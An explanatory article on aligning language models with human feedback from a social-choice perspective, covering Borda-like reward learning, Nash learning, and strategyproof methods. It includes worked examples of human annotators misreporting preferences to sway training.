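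Suppose we draw two of the three responses in the example at random and choose between them with the fitted probability. The probability of c is

(1/3) × (0.567 + 0.633) = 2/5,

and a and b have probabilities 1/3 and 4/15. This is the randomized Borda rule, which is strategyproof. Neither paper makes this connection, but it follows from the equation for the best fit. Fitting the rewards therefore doesn't by itself make lying pay. Lying pays once training pushes the model towards the response with the highest reward.

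Real reward models also differ from the idealized case because one function has to score all responses to all prompts. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues add that reward learning inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to clones. Clones are common in this setting because a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings.

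### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, does not use reward scores. Developers train a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another. They then look for a language model whose responses are preferred as often as possible over those of the strongest opposing model. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for diverging from the base model, the solution is a maximal lottery.

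Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which they trained to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population in which two-fifths rank red, green, blue and three-fifths rank blue, red, green. If two voters hold the first ranking and three hold the second, red has 7 Borda points, blue has 6 and green has 2, although a majority ranks blue first. The model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered red, and the one trained with a form of Nash learning almost always answered blue. Without green as an option, both models answered blue. With three equally common rankings that form a cycle, the Nash learning model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one.

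The experiment shows that training can come close to the theoretical lotteries, but it covers only one question with three answers, and the simulated annotators are honest.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, make a more general case for Nash learning. They prove that a reward model can represent the majority preferences among responses only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, Nash learning without a penalty mixes at least three responses. Standard RLHF without a penalty tends to settle on a single response with or without a Condorcet winner.

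Nash learning mixes responses more often in some populations than in others. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators' rankings are random and that the responses' popularity stays within fixed bounds. The probability that n responses include a Condorcet winner then falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, and almost as fast as 1/n with many. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. But if 51% of annotators rank the same response first, Nash learning always gives that response, while the random ballot gives the other annotators' favourites 49% of the time.

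Halpern and colleagues report a welfare guarantee for Nash learning that Paul Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025. It assumes that each response has a value between 0 and 1 to each annotator, and that annotators prefer y to z with probability σ(η × the difference in value), so a larger η means more consistent choices. For large η, the distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison from each annotator can guarantee less. Standard reward learning without a penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and possibly of order η².

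Consistent choices can hide a large loss. For example, suppose η is 20, 90% of annotators value y at 0.012 and z at 0, and the other 10% value z at 1 and y at 0. The first group chooses y about 56% of the time and the second almost never does, so y wins 50.4% of all comparisons. Nash learning therefore always gives y, although the average value of z is more than nine times as high.

This guarantee assumes that annotators' choices reflect their true values. Maximal lotteries aren't even weakly strategyproof, so an annotator who understands Nash learning may have reason to lie.

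### How one annotator can mislead a model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who lie to influence the model. Each of k annotators assigns weights to the features of a response, and her utility from the response is the weighted sum of its features. She compares n fixed pairs of responses and chooses from each pair with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A dishonest annotator chooses as if she had different weights. The developers want to maximize the annotators' average utility, and assume that the annotators represent the population.

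Suppose annotator 1 gives weight 1 to the first of two features and 0 to the second, while annotator 2 does the reverse. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). With honest reports and enough data, the method chooses a, which has a total value of 1 against 3/4 for b. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of (1, −1), the reported total for a falls to 1/2, so the method chooses b and her utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same report can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator.

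A single dishonest annotator can do far more damage. Consider 11 annotators and three features:

- ten annotators have weights (0.1, 0, 0)
- one annotator has weights (0, 1, 0)
- response a has features (0.99, 0, 0)
- response b has features (0, 0.1, 0.995)

Response a has a total value of 0.99 and b only 0.1, so a should win. Nobody values the third feature, but if the lone annotator reports weights of (0, 0, 1), b's reported total becomes 0.995 and b wins. She gains 0.1, while the total value falls from 0.99 to 0.1. If b has even less of the second feature, almost all the value can be lost.

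The lie works because she overstates how much she cares, while the other ten have weak preferences. She can exaggerate by answering more consistently than her true preferences would lead her to. But the length of the weight vector is capped, here at 1, so she couldn't override the other ten if they all favored response a as strongly as the method allows. If each of them had weights of (1, 0, 0), response a would have a total of 9.9, which no report by one annotator could outweigh.

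### The best that a strategyproof method can guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method with k annotators can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the highest possible total utility, even with more data. In the proof, they treat each response as a separate feature, so annotators can rank the responses in any order. An annotator values her first choice at 1, her second at slightly less than 1 and all others at almost 0.

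For deterministic methods, the result follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the method isn't limited to two responses, one annotator must be a dictator. If she ranks x first and y second, while everyone else ranks y first and x last, the method chooses x, even though x has a total value of 1 and y has a total of almost k.

Language models usually sample their answers, so the bound matters only if it also covers lotteries. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend it to lotteries in their appendix, using a different example. Each annotator has her own first choice, but they all have the same second choice, which comes from a long list of candidates. Dictatorships never choose the shared second choice, and duple schemes rarely include it when the list is long. The expected total is therefore close to 1, while the shared second choice would give almost k.

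This argument treats every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and duple schemes, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other unilateral schemes. For example, a lottery that draws a random annotator and picks her first or second choice with equal probability is strategyproof, and it gives the shared second choice a probability of 1/2.

The following table shows the share of the highest possible total that each of three strategyproof methods achieves with ten annotators. In the last column, each annotator's top two choices are hers alone, her third choice is the same as everyone else's, and she values all three at almost 1.

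| Method | One against nine | Shared second choice | Shared third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship of the odd one out | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random dictatorship | 91% | 10% | 10% |
| Random annotator's first or second choice | 91% | 55% | 10% |

The last column suggests how to repair the proof for methods that use only rankings. Suppose the shared response is in place j on every ballot, below j − 1 responses that only one annotator likes. By Barberà's formulas, places on ballots give the shared response a probability of at most 1/j, and pairwise votes give it at most 2/m, where m is the number of responses. The method therefore achieves at most

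1/k + 1/j + 2/m

of the highest total. If the number of responses is unlimited, j and m can be as large as we like, and the bound approaches 1/k. For methods that also use the strength of preferences, Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Gibbard's 1978 paper, which covers any finite set of strategies.

If no response has a negative value for anyone, uniform random dictatorship always achieves an expected total of at least 1/k of the highest total. This is because each of the k annotators is drawn with probability 1/k, and her favourite response is worth at least as much to her as the response with the highest total. No strategyproof method based on rankings can guarantee more when the number of responses is unlimited. With 1,000 annotators, however, the guarantee is only 0.1%, so it is little help in predicting results in ordinary cases such as the first column of the table.

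### Taking the median of annotators' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the 1/k bound by restricting the possible outcomes. They assume that the average features a model can produce form a box, so developers can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. In the proof of the bound, by contrast, making one response more likely always makes another less likely.

Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

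1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each estimate, construct a set of weights that probably contains the true ones.
3. For every way of picking weights from these sets, take the median weight of each feature separately.
4. Choose the model that performs best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the weights are known exactly, the method is strategyproof. The best model then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With an odd number of annotators, this is a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more of a feature can't change the result by exaggerating, because a larger positive weight doesn't turn a negative median positive.

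With estimated weights, errors can change the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. Apart from logarithmic factors, an annotator can gain at most an amount of order

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the models that training might produce. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The comparisons have to cover all possible models, not only the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them.

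If annotators are honest, the average utility falls short of the maximum by an amount of order

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model. The same limit holds if annotators use any strategy that serves them at least as well as every other, whatever the others do. The second term requires a lot of data. Doubling the number of annotators doubles this term unless each of them makes four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many comparisons in total.

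The first term relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. The median does so if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose a feature can range from −1 to 1, and 60% of annotators give it a weight of 0.1 while 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1, so the method sets the feature to 1, and the average utility is −0.34. Setting it to −1 would give +0.34. Adding more annotators from the same population doesn't close this gap, because a majority vote doesn't account for how strongly the minority feels. Random dictatorship does better, with an average utility of about −0.07.

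Other researchers have proposed paying annotators for honesty. Many of these schemes build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss that her report causes others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed adjusting annotators' influence over time to favour the most accurate, but they assume that annotators care about the estimated rewards, not the model's final behaviour.

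### Sampling from individual annotators

Random dictatorship can also serve as a training method. Developers could train a separate model on each annotator's feedback and draw one of these models at random for every answer. If an annotator's feedback affects only her own model, lying can only make that model worse for her. The probability of drawing each model must be fixed before she gives her feedback.

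Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can often replace the collection. In their setting, where each question has two possible answers, random dictatorship is equivalent to answering each question as a randomly drawn person would. They prove that one set of model parameters can give every person the same expected welfare as this procedure, either exactly or as closely as desired. If there is only one question and 70% of people favour one answer, for instance, the model gives that answer 70% of the time. With many questions, the model matches the procedure's expected welfare but not necessarily the split of answers on each question.

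Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship can lose an unlimited share of welfare. This is consistent with the guarantee of 1/k because the two results measure welfare from different starting points. Suppose nine people each prefer "yes" to "no" by 1, and a tenth prefers "no" to "yes" by 10. If each person's worse answer counts as 0, "no" has a total value of 10 and "yes" has 9. Random dictatorship has an expected total of 9.1, or 91% of the maximum. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure the gain over a coin toss, which has an expected total of 9.5. By that measure, choosing "no" gains 0.5 and random dictatorship loses 0.4.

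The researchers found no such extreme conflict in four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and 2,387 annotators' choices among language-model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and it also spread welfare most evenly when people's choices were nearly free of random error. In the language-model data, it still left some people worse off than random answers would. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare can prevent this, but it requires people to report their preferences honestly. The researchers treated the recorded choices as honest, so the results don't show whether annotators would behave differently if they knew the rule.

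Training a separate model for every annotator would require far more data from each person than developers usually have. According to Halpern and colleagues, methods for personalizing models therefore combine data from many users and estimate only a few numbers for each. This gives annotators less reason to be honest, because one annotator's answers affect the models that represent others. The same problem arises if developers group annotators by their answers and draw a group at random, since an annotator might lie to join a different group or change a group's model.

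Sampling individual models gives every group of annotators a share of the answers proportional to its size. Like the random ballot, it never produces a compromise that is nobody's favourite, such as a neutral wording that every annotator likes almost as much as her first choice.

A malicious annotator also gets a fixed share of the answers. One annotator in 1,000 determines about 1,000 of every million answers, even if the other 999 consider them dangerous. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because an annotator who wants harmful answers asks for them honestly. A maximal lottery would never give a response that all the other annotators rank below the same safe alternative. Developers could first exclude harmful responses using rules that don't depend on the feedback, as legal limits would in a public vote, and then draw an annotator to choose among the rest. They would also need to prevent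 one person from registering multiple accounts, since each would add to her share.

The randomized Copeland rule gives a lone annotator much less power, but it guarantees a Condorcet winner only a 2/m chance of being chosen, where m is the number of possible responses. Even if answers were limited to 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible responses, and the uniformly random pair that the rule compares would almost certainly be two strings of nonsense.

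Developers could instead have the base model produce ten candidates before anyone gives feedback, draw two at random and let the majority choose between them. This would still be strategyproof and would raise the guaranteed chance of winning to 1/5 for a candidate that beats each of the other nine. None of these papers proposes this variant. Annotators would have to vote on every pair used, because predicting the majority from feedback on other pairs would again let them influence one result by lying about another. The chosen answer could also be no better than the best candidate the base model produced.
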